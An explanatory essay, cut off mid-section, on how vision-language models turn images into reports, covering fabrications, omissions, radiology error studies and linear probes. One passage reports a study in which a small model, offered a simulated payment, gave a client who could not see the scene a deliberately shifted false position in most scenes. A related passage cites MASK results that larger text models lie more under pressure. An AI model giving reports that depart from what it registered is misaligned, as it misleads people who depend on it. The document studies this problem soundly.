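# Honest reporting of what a vision-language model perceives

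## What a vision-language model takes in, and what makes its report honest

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read gauges and charts, check equipment for missing parts and draft reports on medical scans. The text is fluent whether or not it matches the image. It may mention a cup that is not in the photograph, omit one that is, or state as certain something that the photograph leaves unclear. Researchers call many of these errors hallucinations, or object hallucinations when the model invents an object.

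People who rely on these descriptions, such as blind users or staff at a clinic without a radiologist, often cannot check them. It therefore matters why a description is wrong as well as how often errors occur. A model can give the same wrong answer whether its internal processing missed the relevant detail or captured it. These two faults need different fixes, and telling them apart requires tracing how the model turns an image into words.

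### From pixels to words

Most current vision-language models have a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which has learned to continue text. A small network called the projector connects them.

Software first resizes the image and cuts it into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). The encoder in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 14-pixel patches on images 336 pixels wide, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and combines information from different patches as it does so, so the vector for a strip of metal can include information about the plate next to it. Other numbers record each patch's position in the image.

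The model then compresses the image. In a typical case described in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025), a tile of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches, and merging each block of four leaves 256 "visual tokens". The paper describes this step as an information bottleneck that limits computation. Each token stands for 28 by 28 pixels, so in a wide shot of a dinner table, a fork may take up only two or three tokens.

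The projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses to represent words. It can be much smaller than the models it connects. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, and trained only a projector of 50 million. The language model had therefore learned all its expectations about the world before it received any images.

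In most models the visual tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on what precedes it. The image's own vectors are therefore the same whatever the user asks. The question comes into play afterwards, when the language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At step $t$ it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

$$P(w_t \mid \text{visual tokens},\ \text{question},\ w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

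picks one, appends it and repeats. Image and text feed the same probability. After "a plate, a knife and a", the word "fork" is likely on the strength of the text alone. What the model expects from text, before the image comes into account, is its language prior.

A model can answer many questions about images from its prior, without seeing the images. Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the questions of MMMU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test built around images, with and without the images. It scored 56.8% with them and 42.3% without, while random guessing would score about 12%. On art questions from a related test, it did better without the images (63.3% against 56.7%).

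When a picture conflicts with what a model has learned to expect, the model's answer may follow either one. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, altered pictures so that a familiar thing had an unusual number of parts, such as a car with six wheels. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, and 77% of the errors gave the usual number. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures. Models seem to handle colour differently. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) reports tests with recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, in which models often gave the colour in the picture even when the question asked for the usual one. The usual colour gained probability in the models' middle and later layers, and the pictured colour became more probable than it only in the last layers.

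### Supplied, encoded, used, stated

Content can be lost from a report, or added to it by mistake, at four stages: when the input is supplied, when the model encodes it in vectors, when the model uses the encoded content to work out an answer, and when it states the answer in text.

Information can be lost before the model runs. Software may shrink the photograph until a detail disappears, or fail to attach it, and the model may describe the missing detail or photograph anyway. The user's words are also input, and they can introduce things the image doesn't show, as "What colour is the fork?" does when there is no fork. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* that models often treat things named in the text as part of the image when nothing in the image supports them.

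*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the middle stages with a model that calls a red traffic light green. The vectors may never have contained the information that the light was red, or they may have contained it without the model using it in its answer. The answer "green" is the same either way. A better encoder would help only if the information was missing from the vectors.

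*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) illustrates the difference between using content and stating it. Small models saw a red circle above an axis numbered 0 to 20 and reported its position to a client who could not see the scene and would move to whatever number they gave. In some runs, the prompt promised a simulated payment that was highest if the client ended up three units to one side of the circle. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, an open model, gave the correct position in all 120 scenes when asked a neutral question, and again when the payment rewarded accuracy. When the payment rewarded the shifted number, the model gave exactly that number in 87 of the 120 scenes, and in all 120 when the position was supplied as text instead of an image. An inability to read the scenes cannot explain this, but the neutral question was asked in a separate conversation, so it does not show what the model read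 when it gave a false report. Hasani Balyani draws no conclusion about intent.

### What "perceives" can mean

None of this requires a model to have visual experience. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) clarify how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about internal representation, and their distinctions also apply to the word "perceives".

In the weakest sense, a model perceives whatever information is in its input. The pixels differ depending on whether a fork is on the table, so in this sense the model perceives whether one is there. This sense is too broad for judging reports because it doesn't allow for misperception. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the view, who reaches to the wrong side even though their eyes receive as much information as before about where things are.

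In a stricter sense, a model has registered information only if someone can recover it from the model's internal states by simple means, such as a probe (a small classifier trained on those states). The model may still not use that information, so in the strictest sense the information must change the answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion of this kind, proposed by Harding in 2023, that the system must use the information to perform the task. One way to look for such use is to change only the relevant part of an image. Hasani Balyani did this with pairs of scenes that differed only in the circle's position, and Qwen2.5-VL 3B's answers changed to match that position in every pair.

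### Three demands on a report

A report should be true to both the image and what the model registered, and it should express no more certainty than the evidence allows.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy from honesty in text models. It takes a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, then pressures the model to state something else. A belief is inaccurate if it differs from the facts, and a statement is a lie if it differs from the model's belief and serves to convince someone. Across 27 models of that time, more training compute correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60), so a model's accuracy score can't be used to judge its honesty.

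Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, includes a similar requirement about confidence. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning. Both parts matter because a model can accurately express confidence that it has no grounds for. When an image can't settle a question, *MoHoBench* (2025) counts conveying the uncertainty as honest and making up an answer as a failure.

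One photograph is enough to distinguish the three. It shows a table laid for one, with a plate, a knife, a glass and a folded napkin, but no fork. A spoon lies partly under the napkin to the left of the plate, with only its plain metal handle showing.

Suppose the model registers the handle as a fork's and writes, "There seems to be a fork under the napkin, though only the handle shows." The statement is false, but it is a sincere mistake because it matches what the model registered and the hedge suits the evidence.

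Suppose instead that the model registers the same fork, but the user says the fork is probably missing, and the model replies, "Yes, it may well be." This reply is true of the photograph and suitably cautious. But it goes against what the model registered, and it is right only because the model misread the photograph and then deferred to a user who was correct.

Suppose the model sees little more than a handle, correctly guesses that it registers a spoon, and writes, "There is definitely no fork on this table." The sentence is true and matches what the model registered. But a handle alone doesn't justify "definitely", because on another table the same handle could belong to a fork. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives this lucky guess full credit.

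Current models often fail to report that something is missing from an image. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 photographs in which one essential part of an object had been edited out, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. In October 2026 they asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the original photographs. For the edited ones, they reported the part missing in 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 98% for people. The scores show that the models' answers were untrue to the image, but not whether the models had registered that the part was missing.

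### Counting fabrications and omissions

A finding is one thing that a human or machine reader reports as present in an image. A report can mention a thing without claiming it is present. For example, *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) lists phrases such as "a bench for people to sit on" and "no people are visible", which mention people without saying that any are in the image. A fabrication is a finding that is not in the image, whether or not the reader meant to deceive. An omission is something relevant in the image that the report leaves out.

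When a reader answers a yes-or-no question about each image, four counts fully describe the reader's performance. The table compares GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models that Luo and colleagues tested, with local radiologists who looked for active tuberculosis on chest X-rays in China. The model's counts are calculated from Luo and colleagues' percentages, and the radiologists' counts come from *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*.

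| Reader | Present, reported | Present, not reported (omission) | Absent, reported (fabrication) | Absent, not reported | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, essential parts | 451 | 1 | 240 | 212 | 99.8% | 46.9% |
| Radiologists, tuberculosis | 25 | 51 | 26 | 3,603 | 32.9% | 99.3% |

Sensitivity is the share of present things that a reader reports as present, which is 25 of 76 for the radiologists. Specificity is the share of absent things that a reader reports as absent, which is 212 of 452 for the model. The radiologists often missed things that were there, while the model often reported things that weren't. Overall accuracy would obscure the radiologists' omissions, since they were right about 98% of the X-rays, mostly because few people had tuberculosis.

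The rarity of the disease also affects how the error rates compare. Of the radiologists' 51 positive reports, 26 were wrong, about half. Of the model's 691, 240 were wrong, about a third. The radiologists therefore fabricated more often than the model per reported finding, but far less often per absent finding. A "hallucination rate" means little without its denominator, and even less if it combines invented findings with missed ones. The definition in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) would allow such a rate, because it counts both as hallucinations.

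### Why radiology, and where the comparison fails

Like a vision-language model, a radiologist turns images into written reports for people who act on them. The radiologist's reports can also be checked against later evidence, such as a biopsy, another kind of scan or the course of the illness. Researchers have used these checks to classify radiologists' errors, to separate their ability from their readiness to report, and to test whether a second reader helps. They have also compared readers on the same images. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, an expert and a group of trainees had similar sensitivity (79% and 75%), but the expert had much higher specificity (81% compared with 58%).

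The later evidence is not always independent of the readers. The review *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy* found ten suitable studies, of which four used pathology to establish the diagnosis and six used radiology. The labels or judgments that a study takes as the truth are its reference standard. If they come from experts who read the same images, a model's "sensitivity" is only its rate of agreement with those experts, who can miss many cases. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reports that experts reading X-rays of human cadavers found between 16% and 38% of the cases of inflammation at the root of a tooth that tissue examination confirmed. The tuberculosis counts above call for the same caution because their reference standard was a panel of experts.

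The comparison also has limits. An eye tracker can record whether a radiologist's gaze reached a spot that the report missed, but a model has no gaze to track because all the patches enter together. The nearest substitute is attention, the weights that govern how much one token draws on another. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it did not, but that is an average over many images, so it cannot show whether the model overlooked one particular wheel.

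A model may also have seen the test images and their answers during training, because published material ends up in training data. The organizers of a reading study, by contrast, can choose X-rays that are new to every participant. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, faced this problem when recent models' descriptions of film scenes were about as good as the best human ones. They repeated the test with 100 pictures that nobody had posted online, and the models again came close to the human level. Editing a known photograph, as Luo and colleagues did, also guards against memorization, because the answer for the original is then wrong.

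## Kinds of error: not found, not recognized, wrongly judged, invented

A report that leaves out a lung nodule reads the same whether the radiologist never looked at that part of the lung, took the nodule for a blood vessel, or noticed it and judged it harmless. All three count as omissions when sensitivity is calculated, but they call for different remedies. Since the 1970s, researchers have told them apart by recording where radiologists look. A vision-language model has no gaze to record, so researchers question it or read its written reasoning instead.

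### Where the gaze rested

In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of cancer. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so the recordings show which parts of an X-ray a reader could have inspected closely. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how the misses were sorted. If the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of a nodule (about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away), the miss was a search error. If the gaze came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a recognition error, because the reader had apparently failed to pick the nodule out from its surroundings. If the gaze stayed longer, it was a decision error, on the assumption that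 the reader had noticed the spot and dismissed it. Search errors made up about 30% of all errors, recognition errors 25% and decision errors 45%.

There is some evidence that readers who look at a spot for a long time are usually evaluating it. In *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981) added artificial nodules to normal chest films and tracked the gaze of four radiologists as they searched. They counted a "comparative scan" whenever the gaze left a nodule, moved at least 5 degrees away and came back. Of the nodules that the radiologists looked at but did not report, 86% received such a scan, compared with 19% of those they reported with high confidence. Looking back and forth between an unreported spot and the normal anatomy suggests that the reader suspected a nodule and then decided against it. The sample was small, since each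 radiologist saw the same ten images six times.

The 600-millisecond cut-off is harder to defend. In another experiment by Carmody and colleagues, a cross marked the place to judge, and the X-ray then appeared for 60 to 480 milliseconds. Accuracy on nodules stopped improving after 180 milliseconds, at about 84%, and for the faintest nodules it was only 53% even at the longest exposure. According to the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others, so a single cut-off will put some errors in the wrong class. Moving the cut-off would not eliminate decision errors, however. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that readers in one study had looked at 65% of the nodules they missed for more than a second.

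The share of each kind of error also changes with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* reports relatively few decision errors in lung screening with CT, which shows the chest in slices so that structures don't overlap. In a simulated flight through the colon, most errors were in recognition and almost none were in search. The 30–25–45 split therefore applies to nodules on chest X-rays, and there is no reason to expect it in other tasks.

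Knowing the kind of error can prevent a useless remedy. If radiologists missed nodules mainly because they skipped parts of the lung, forcing them to cover every part should help. Carmody and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which radiologists viewed chest films in six separate sections. The radiologists found no more nodules than when they saw the whole film, and they made 37% more false reports. The researchers think this happened because the radiologists could no longer compare a doubtful spot with the rest of the chest.

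### Errors in ordinary practice

Hospitals do not track radiologists' eye movements, so studies of everyday errors use case records. In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) reviewed 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses that radiologists at a US Army medical centre had discussed at problem-case conferences over eight years. AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* reports that radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination in 196 of these cases (30%).

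*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports how Kim and Mansfield classified the 1,269 errors. The largest class, at 42%, was under-reading, in which the report omitted a visible abnormality. Satisfaction of search, in which a radiologist finds one abnormality and misses another, accounted for 22%. Faulty reasoning (attributing an abnormality to the wrong cause) made up 9%, and missed abnormalities outside the area of interest, many of them on the first or last slice of a scan, made up 7%. In another 6%, the radiologist had relied uncritically on an earlier report. Models make a similar error when they follow the text they receive over the image.

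Brady also gives a rule of thumb that 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning that the reader failed to identify the abnormality. This seems to conflict with the eye-tracking result, in which decision errors formed the largest class. Much of the conflict probably comes from the evidence available to the person classifying the errors. A reviewer who has only the image and the report will classify a visible but unmentioned abnormality as under-reading, even if the radiologist studied the spot for three seconds and dismissed it. Anyone who classifies a model's errors from its descriptions alone has the same difficulty.

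Kim and Mansfield's records are also of little use for estimating how often radiologists report illness in healthy people, because they cover only delayed diagnoses, where the patient was ill and somebody missed it.

Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes fail to report another, an error called "satisfaction of search". In one of Brady's examples, a radiologist reading a CT scan of a patient with kidney cancer reported spread to the lungs and lymph nodes but did not report a further tumour in the pancreas. Several studies cast doubt on the cause the name implies, that the reader was content with the first discovery and stopped looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* cites a study in which readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. Brunyé and colleagues describe work in which finding one nodule did not impair the detection of further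 nodules but changed readers' willingness to report them. In Kundel, Nodine and Toto (1999), *Eye-position study of the effects of a verbal prompt and pictorial backgrounds*, prominent abnormalities did not alter the path of the search but interfered with recognizing nodules. The newer name, "subsequent search misses", has the advantage of not implying a cause.

Readers can also overlook something large while searching for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla into a few of the slices. Four of the radiologists noticed it and none of the novices did, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. The gorilla had no medical importance, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers similar experiments in which the unexpected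 object was a clinically relevant finding, such as a large breast mass. An omission may therefore reflect the reader's task, and a model may likewise omit something because its prompt asks for something else.

### Questions in place of gaze

In July 2026 Murlidaran and Eckstein published a scheme of this kind for vision-language models. They tested four older captioning systems and five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, all released between 2017 and 2025. The images were 100 everyday photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection, and 100 film frames showing complicated social situations. Twenty people described each image and 50 others voted for the best description. An object counted as relevant if it was in the scene and the winning description mentioned it.

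The older systems contain a separate object detector, so the researchers could check whether it had drawn a box around a missing object and how it had labelled the box. The companies behind the newer models do not disclose how those models work, so Murlidaran and Eckstein picked out descriptions that differed from the human ones and asked the model follow-up questions.

In one film frame, the oldest system, from 2017, failed to detect a flashlight that Gemini found. Suppose a newer model had left the flashlight out of its description. The first question would point to a landmark without naming the object: "Is the person next to the wall holding anything?" If the answer is no, the miss is a detection error. If the answer is yes, the next question asks what the object is. If the answer is "a gun", the miss is a recognition error. If the answer is "a flashlight", the model can evidently name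 the object but left it out, which Murlidaran and Eckstein call a scene understanding error.

These classes resemble search, recognition and decision errors, though the last class matches decision errors only loosely. A radiologist who dismisses a nodule has judged that it is not a nodule. A model that leaves out a flashlight may have judged it irrelevant, or may just have followed its prompt, which asked for one sentence and told the model to avoid objects that did not help explain the scene. The procedure includes no question about why the model left something out.

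The scheme also defines hallucination narrowly. It covers only objects that are neither in the scene nor a misreading of something that is, such as a frisbee that the 2017 system mentioned. When Gemini mistook a wall lamp for a second gun, that counted as a recognition error. But the second gun isn't in the image either, and it misleads someone who relies on the description as badly as the frisbee does. The hallucination rate alone therefore understates how often models report things that aren't there.

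With that reservation, the progress is large. The older systems made many errors of every kind on the film frames, and the five newer models made almost none on either set of images. The newer models still sometimes relied on different parts of an image than people did, which the researchers tested by covering a third of each image at a time and measuring how much the description changed. This difference does not necessarily make a description false.

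Murlidaran and Eckstein also scored how similar each description was to the best human one by comparing vectors that represent the meaning of the two texts. Descriptions without errors averaged 0.71. Those with a hallucination averaged 0.38, those with a detection or recognition error about 0.41, and those with a scene understanding error 0.47. These averages pool all nine models. Most of the errors came from the older systems, which wrote poorer descriptions anyway, so the differences probably overstate how much a single error lowers the score.

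### Can the question create the perception?

Asking whether a person is holding something suggests that they are. The first follow-up question doesn't name the object, so the model cannot just repeat the word "flashlight", but it can still be biased towards answering "yes". Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, found strong biases towards "yes" or "no" when they asked six models whether particular findings were present on chest X-rays. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" so often that the average of sensitivity and specificity was 52.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 50.0% for LLaVA-NeXT, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2-VL leaned towards "no" and confirmed only 20.8% of the findings that were present.

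These habits would distort the classes. A model that tends to answer yes would pass the first question about a flashlight it had not detected, so its detection error would look like a recognition error. A model that tends to answer no would seem to make more detection errors than it does. The naming question is harder to pass by habit, although a model might guess "flashlight" because the room is dark.

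Radiologists react to leading instructions too. In the experiment by Kundel and colleagues, radiologists viewed the same images twice, first with instructions to report any abnormalities and then to report any abnormalities including nodules. Mentioning nodules made them look early at the places where nodules are likely and accept weaker evidence. They reported more real nodules and more false ones, but their ability to tell the two apart did not change. A nodule first reported at the second viewing may therefore be one the reader never looked at during the first.

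In one respect the method works better on models. In most of them the image's vectors do not depend on the question, so asking it can't add information about the image to them. If a model names the flashlight and could not have guessed it, the information was already in the vectors when the model wrote its first description. To rule out guessing, a researcher could ask the same question about a person with empty hands, or about the same frame with the flashlight edited out. If the model still answers "flashlight", its original answer is not evidence that it perceived one. Murlidaran and Eckstein's procedure includes no such control. Their division of errors into kinds is therefore less certain than their finding that errors became rare, because whether the description omits an object doesn't depend on the model's later answers.

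### Fabrications and omissions on chest X-rays

Models of the same generation appear to do much worse on medical images. Wang and Li gave six models 856 chest X-rays from one institution and made three requests about each: describe all the findings, say whether one particular finding is present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). The 15,408 answers contained 22,560 fabrications and 13,542 omissions.

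| Model | Fabrications | Omissions | Fabrications per omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6,143 | 1,061 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,039 | 1,303 | 3.1 |
| InternVL2 | 4,309 | 2,618 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,430 | 2,860 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2,845 | 2,864 | 1.0 |
| BiomedCLIP | 1,794 | 2,836 | 0.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash omitted the least and fabricated the most. BiomedCLIP, which picks findings from a fixed list instead of writing text, fabricated the least and had nearly the most omissions. Part of the difference between models therefore seems to lie in how readily they report anything at all. (GPT-5.1's row is not strictly comparable with the others: its counts come from keyword matching, while another language model judged the rest.)

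The type of error also varied with how common the finding was. The models most often invented common findings, namely lung opacity, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, with fabrication rates between 24% and 30%. They most often missed rarer findings, including 75% of fractures and 71% of collapsed lungs. Wang and Li attribute this pattern to how often the findings appear in the models' training data. The fracture figure comes from only 18 X-rays, and the labels for rare findings are unreliable.

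The 153 normal X-rays have no findings to omit, so any error that the keyword matching caught on them had to be a fabrication. The matching flagged 89.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, 54.0% of GPT-5.1's and 7.6% of BiomedCLIP's. Case collections like Kim and Mansfield's have almost no way to record this kind of failure.

Two features of the test inflate the count of fabrications. First, a differential diagnosis is supposed to include conditions the patient may not have, and naming a possibility is not the same as reporting a finding. Yet answers to the request for one contributed 8,375 fabrications, more than answers to either of the other requests. Second, the labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports, so if a radiologist missed a finding and the model correctly reported it, the finding counts as invented. Neither problem explains the whole result, since the models also made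 many errors when they only had to describe what was visible. GPT-5.1 made at least one error in 86.9% of those descriptions.

### What reasoning traces add

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning offers another way to sort errors. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult cases, each with one image and one unambiguous diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. Of the five models tested in August 2025, GPT-5 scored highest with 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29%. Through the developer interface, GPT-5's score rose only from 25% at the lowest reasoning setting to 26% at the highest, while the average response took six times as long.

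That ranking changed in November 2025, when Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the developer interface. It correctly located and diagnosed an inflamed appendix that GPT-5 had mistaken for a folded section of bowel. The team also announced a larger second version of the test.

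The researchers drew up a taxonomy of errors from the models' reasoning, basing it partly on Kim and Mansfield's. Perceptual errors include missing a finding, reporting one that isn't there and putting a real one in the wrong place. Interpretive errors include giving a finding the wrong explanation and settling on a diagnosis too early. A communication error occurs when the conclusion contradicts the findings. For example, GPT-5 noted a narrow heart and lowered diaphragms on an abnormal chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal.

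A single answer can contain several of these errors. One image showed a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 did not mention it and described multiple cysts in normal kidneys. It then diagnosed an inherited disease that fills the kidneys with cysts. A reader who sees only a score of zero for the diagnosis cannot tell that the model missed one finding and invented another.

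The prompt, which required the single most specific diagnosis and allowed no explanations or expressions of uncertainty, may have caused some errors. In one case with two abnormal connections between bones of the foot, GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning but named only one in its answer. Datta and colleagues suspect that the request for a single diagnosis was responsible. They describe their categories as observed tendencies, not established mechanisms. That caution is right, because a model's vectors may still have contained a swelling that its written reasoning never mentions. The taxonomy comes with examples but no counts, so it can't be used to determine which kind of error is most common.

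*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Neural-MedBench, a set of 200 tasks based on 120 neurology cases, and counts errors by type. Two neurologists independently classified 100 wrong answers by their main error. They attributed 51% to faulty reasoning, meaning that the model described the features correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Perceptual failures such as missed lesions made up 27%, invented findings 13% and gaps in medical knowledge 9%. The neurologists' agreement was high (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

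Jing and colleagues, who built Neural-MedBench, conclude that reasoning limits current models more than perception does. Datta and colleagues, who built Radiology's Last Exam, stress perceptual errors, particularly missed findings. Radiology's Last Exam supplies an image and no patient history, so a model that misses the finding has little other information to use. Neural-MedBench adds clinical notes and patient records, which give the model more to reason about and may mention some of the features that it then appears to have observed. The 51% figure also describes only wrong answers, on cases that remained after the researchers used baseline models to remove the easy ones.

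Those cases are hard even for senior physicians, who gave the right diagnosis in 40.0% of the most direct tasks and 15.0% of those that took the form of a longer dialogue. GPT-5 scored 36.7% and 19.5% on the same two groups, so in 2025 a model was already ahead of the physicians on the longer dialogues.

### Why everyday scenes and medical images differ

Murlidaran and Eckstein's study and Wang and Li's both tested GPT-5.1. The model made almost no errors in one study but made errors in most of its open-ended descriptions in the other, so better models can't explain why the descriptions of the film frames were more accurate. The difference must come from the images or from what the researchers asked for and counted.

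Length is one reason models invent things. A model that gives the gist of a scene in one sentence has few opportunities to do so. When Wang and Li asked GPT-5.1 for every visible finding, with locations and severity, its answers averaged more than 2,000 characters, and 86.9% of them contained an error. When they asked about one finding at a time, that share fell to 29.8%.

The results also depend on what each test counts. In the everyday test, an object counted only if it appeared in the description that online workers liked best, so the test covers things that an untrained person notices and thinks worth mentioning. It would usually not count a mistake about a small background object that the description left out. Medical tests count findings that take years of training to see, and Datta and colleagues chose cases on which even trainees usually fail. However, the choice of hard cases can't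 fully explain the difference in results, because Wang and Li's X-rays included normal ones and many with common findings.

Another possibility is that expectation helps with ordinary photographs and film scenes but hurts with normal X-rays. In an ordinary scene, things that usually appear together are mostly all present, so a model that relies on its language prior will mostly be right. On a normal X-ray, a model that expects common diseases will be wrong every time it follows that expectation. The results of *MissingBench-Verified* fit this account. Its edited photographs show everyday objects with an essential part missing, and even models newer than GPT-5.1 often failed to notice.

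## Evidence the model registered but did not report

If someone edits the spout out of an image of a kettle and a model still describes the spout, the model's answer and its replies to follow-up questions don't reliably show whether its vectors captured the change. Researchers with access to the model's internals can examine the vectors instead.

### What a linear probe shows

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model itself unchanged. Suppose the question is whether a model encodes that a traffic light is red. The researcher runs the model on many photographs of traffic lights, saves the vector $h$ from one layer each time, and labels it "red" or "not red". Training then finds a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for which

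$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for the red lights and low for the others. If the probe also classifies new photographs correctly, the colour is recoverable from the vector.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful enough classifier could work out the colour from the pixels alone. A weighted sum can do little processing itself, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already done most of the processing needed to identify the colour.

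A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information. It may also be detecting something else, for instance something that tends to appear near red lights, and it may miss information that a weighted sum can't extract.

To test whether a model uses the information its vectors encode, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) describes such an experiment on InternVL2-1B, a small model whose vectors encoded counts that differed from the counts it stated. Shifting the vectors along the direction that the probe had found improved the model's counting, although shifts beyond a certain size made it worse. The encoded count can therefore influence the answer, but this result does not establish how much it did so in the unmodified model.

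### Comparing a model with its own encoder

Early evidence suggested that vision-language models saw poorly. Most open models in early 2024 used CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) identified pairs of images to which CLIP gave similar vectors but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, gave different ones. The researchers wrote questions about the visible differences in each pair and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly for both images. Every model they tested struggled, including GPT-4V. If an encoder gives two images nearly the same vector, the language model has little information to tell them apart.

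Another paper from the same year, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), attributed the errors to a later stage, where language models failed to turn the information they received into correct answers. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested this explanation by comparing models with their own encoders. They used four encoders, each connected to the same language model, Vicuna, with the encoder's weights unchanged. On each task, they scored both the full model's answers and a direct readout of the encoder's vectors.

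In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second image has four, labelled A to D. The full model had to name the letter of the corresponding point. For the readout, the researchers took the encoder's vectors at the five points and chose the option most similar to the reference. They also ran the full model with a blank image. These are the results for DINOv2:

| Task | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
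|---|---|---|---|
| Same point under new light or viewpoint | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part of a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Part with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Which object is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Same art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the three matching tasks and 50% on the nearer-object and art-style tasks. So on most of the tasks, the full model did about as well as it would have without the image, and it favored much the same answer letters.

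Fu and colleagues next looked for where the information was lost. The readout still worked on vectors from the projector and most layers of the language model, though its performance sometimes dropped sharply in the last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) even reports that language models refine the visual information they receive. Fu and colleagues found that adjusting the prompt helped little. When they trained the encoder, projector and language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable parameters, training the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks.

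The comparison somewhat favors the readout, however, because the researchers give it the positions of the five points, while the full model has to find the points, match them to their letters and understand the question. These extra steps may account for part of the gap. Training the language model increased its attention to the marked points, which fits that explanation. Either way, the encoder did not cause the errors on these tasks, so a better one would not have fixed them.

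That conclusion doesn't extend to every task. Fu and colleagues note that people still judge three-dimensional shape better than vision encoders do. The language model can also make up for weak vectors. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* when they limited how much information could pass between the vectors in three CLIP-based models.

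Models may leave this information unused partly because language models work best with things that have names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models did much better on nameable things than on unnameable ones, although probes found enough information in the vectors for both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

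Pictures that contradict common knowledge should reveal when a model answers without using the image. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards, other game boards and optical illusions. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

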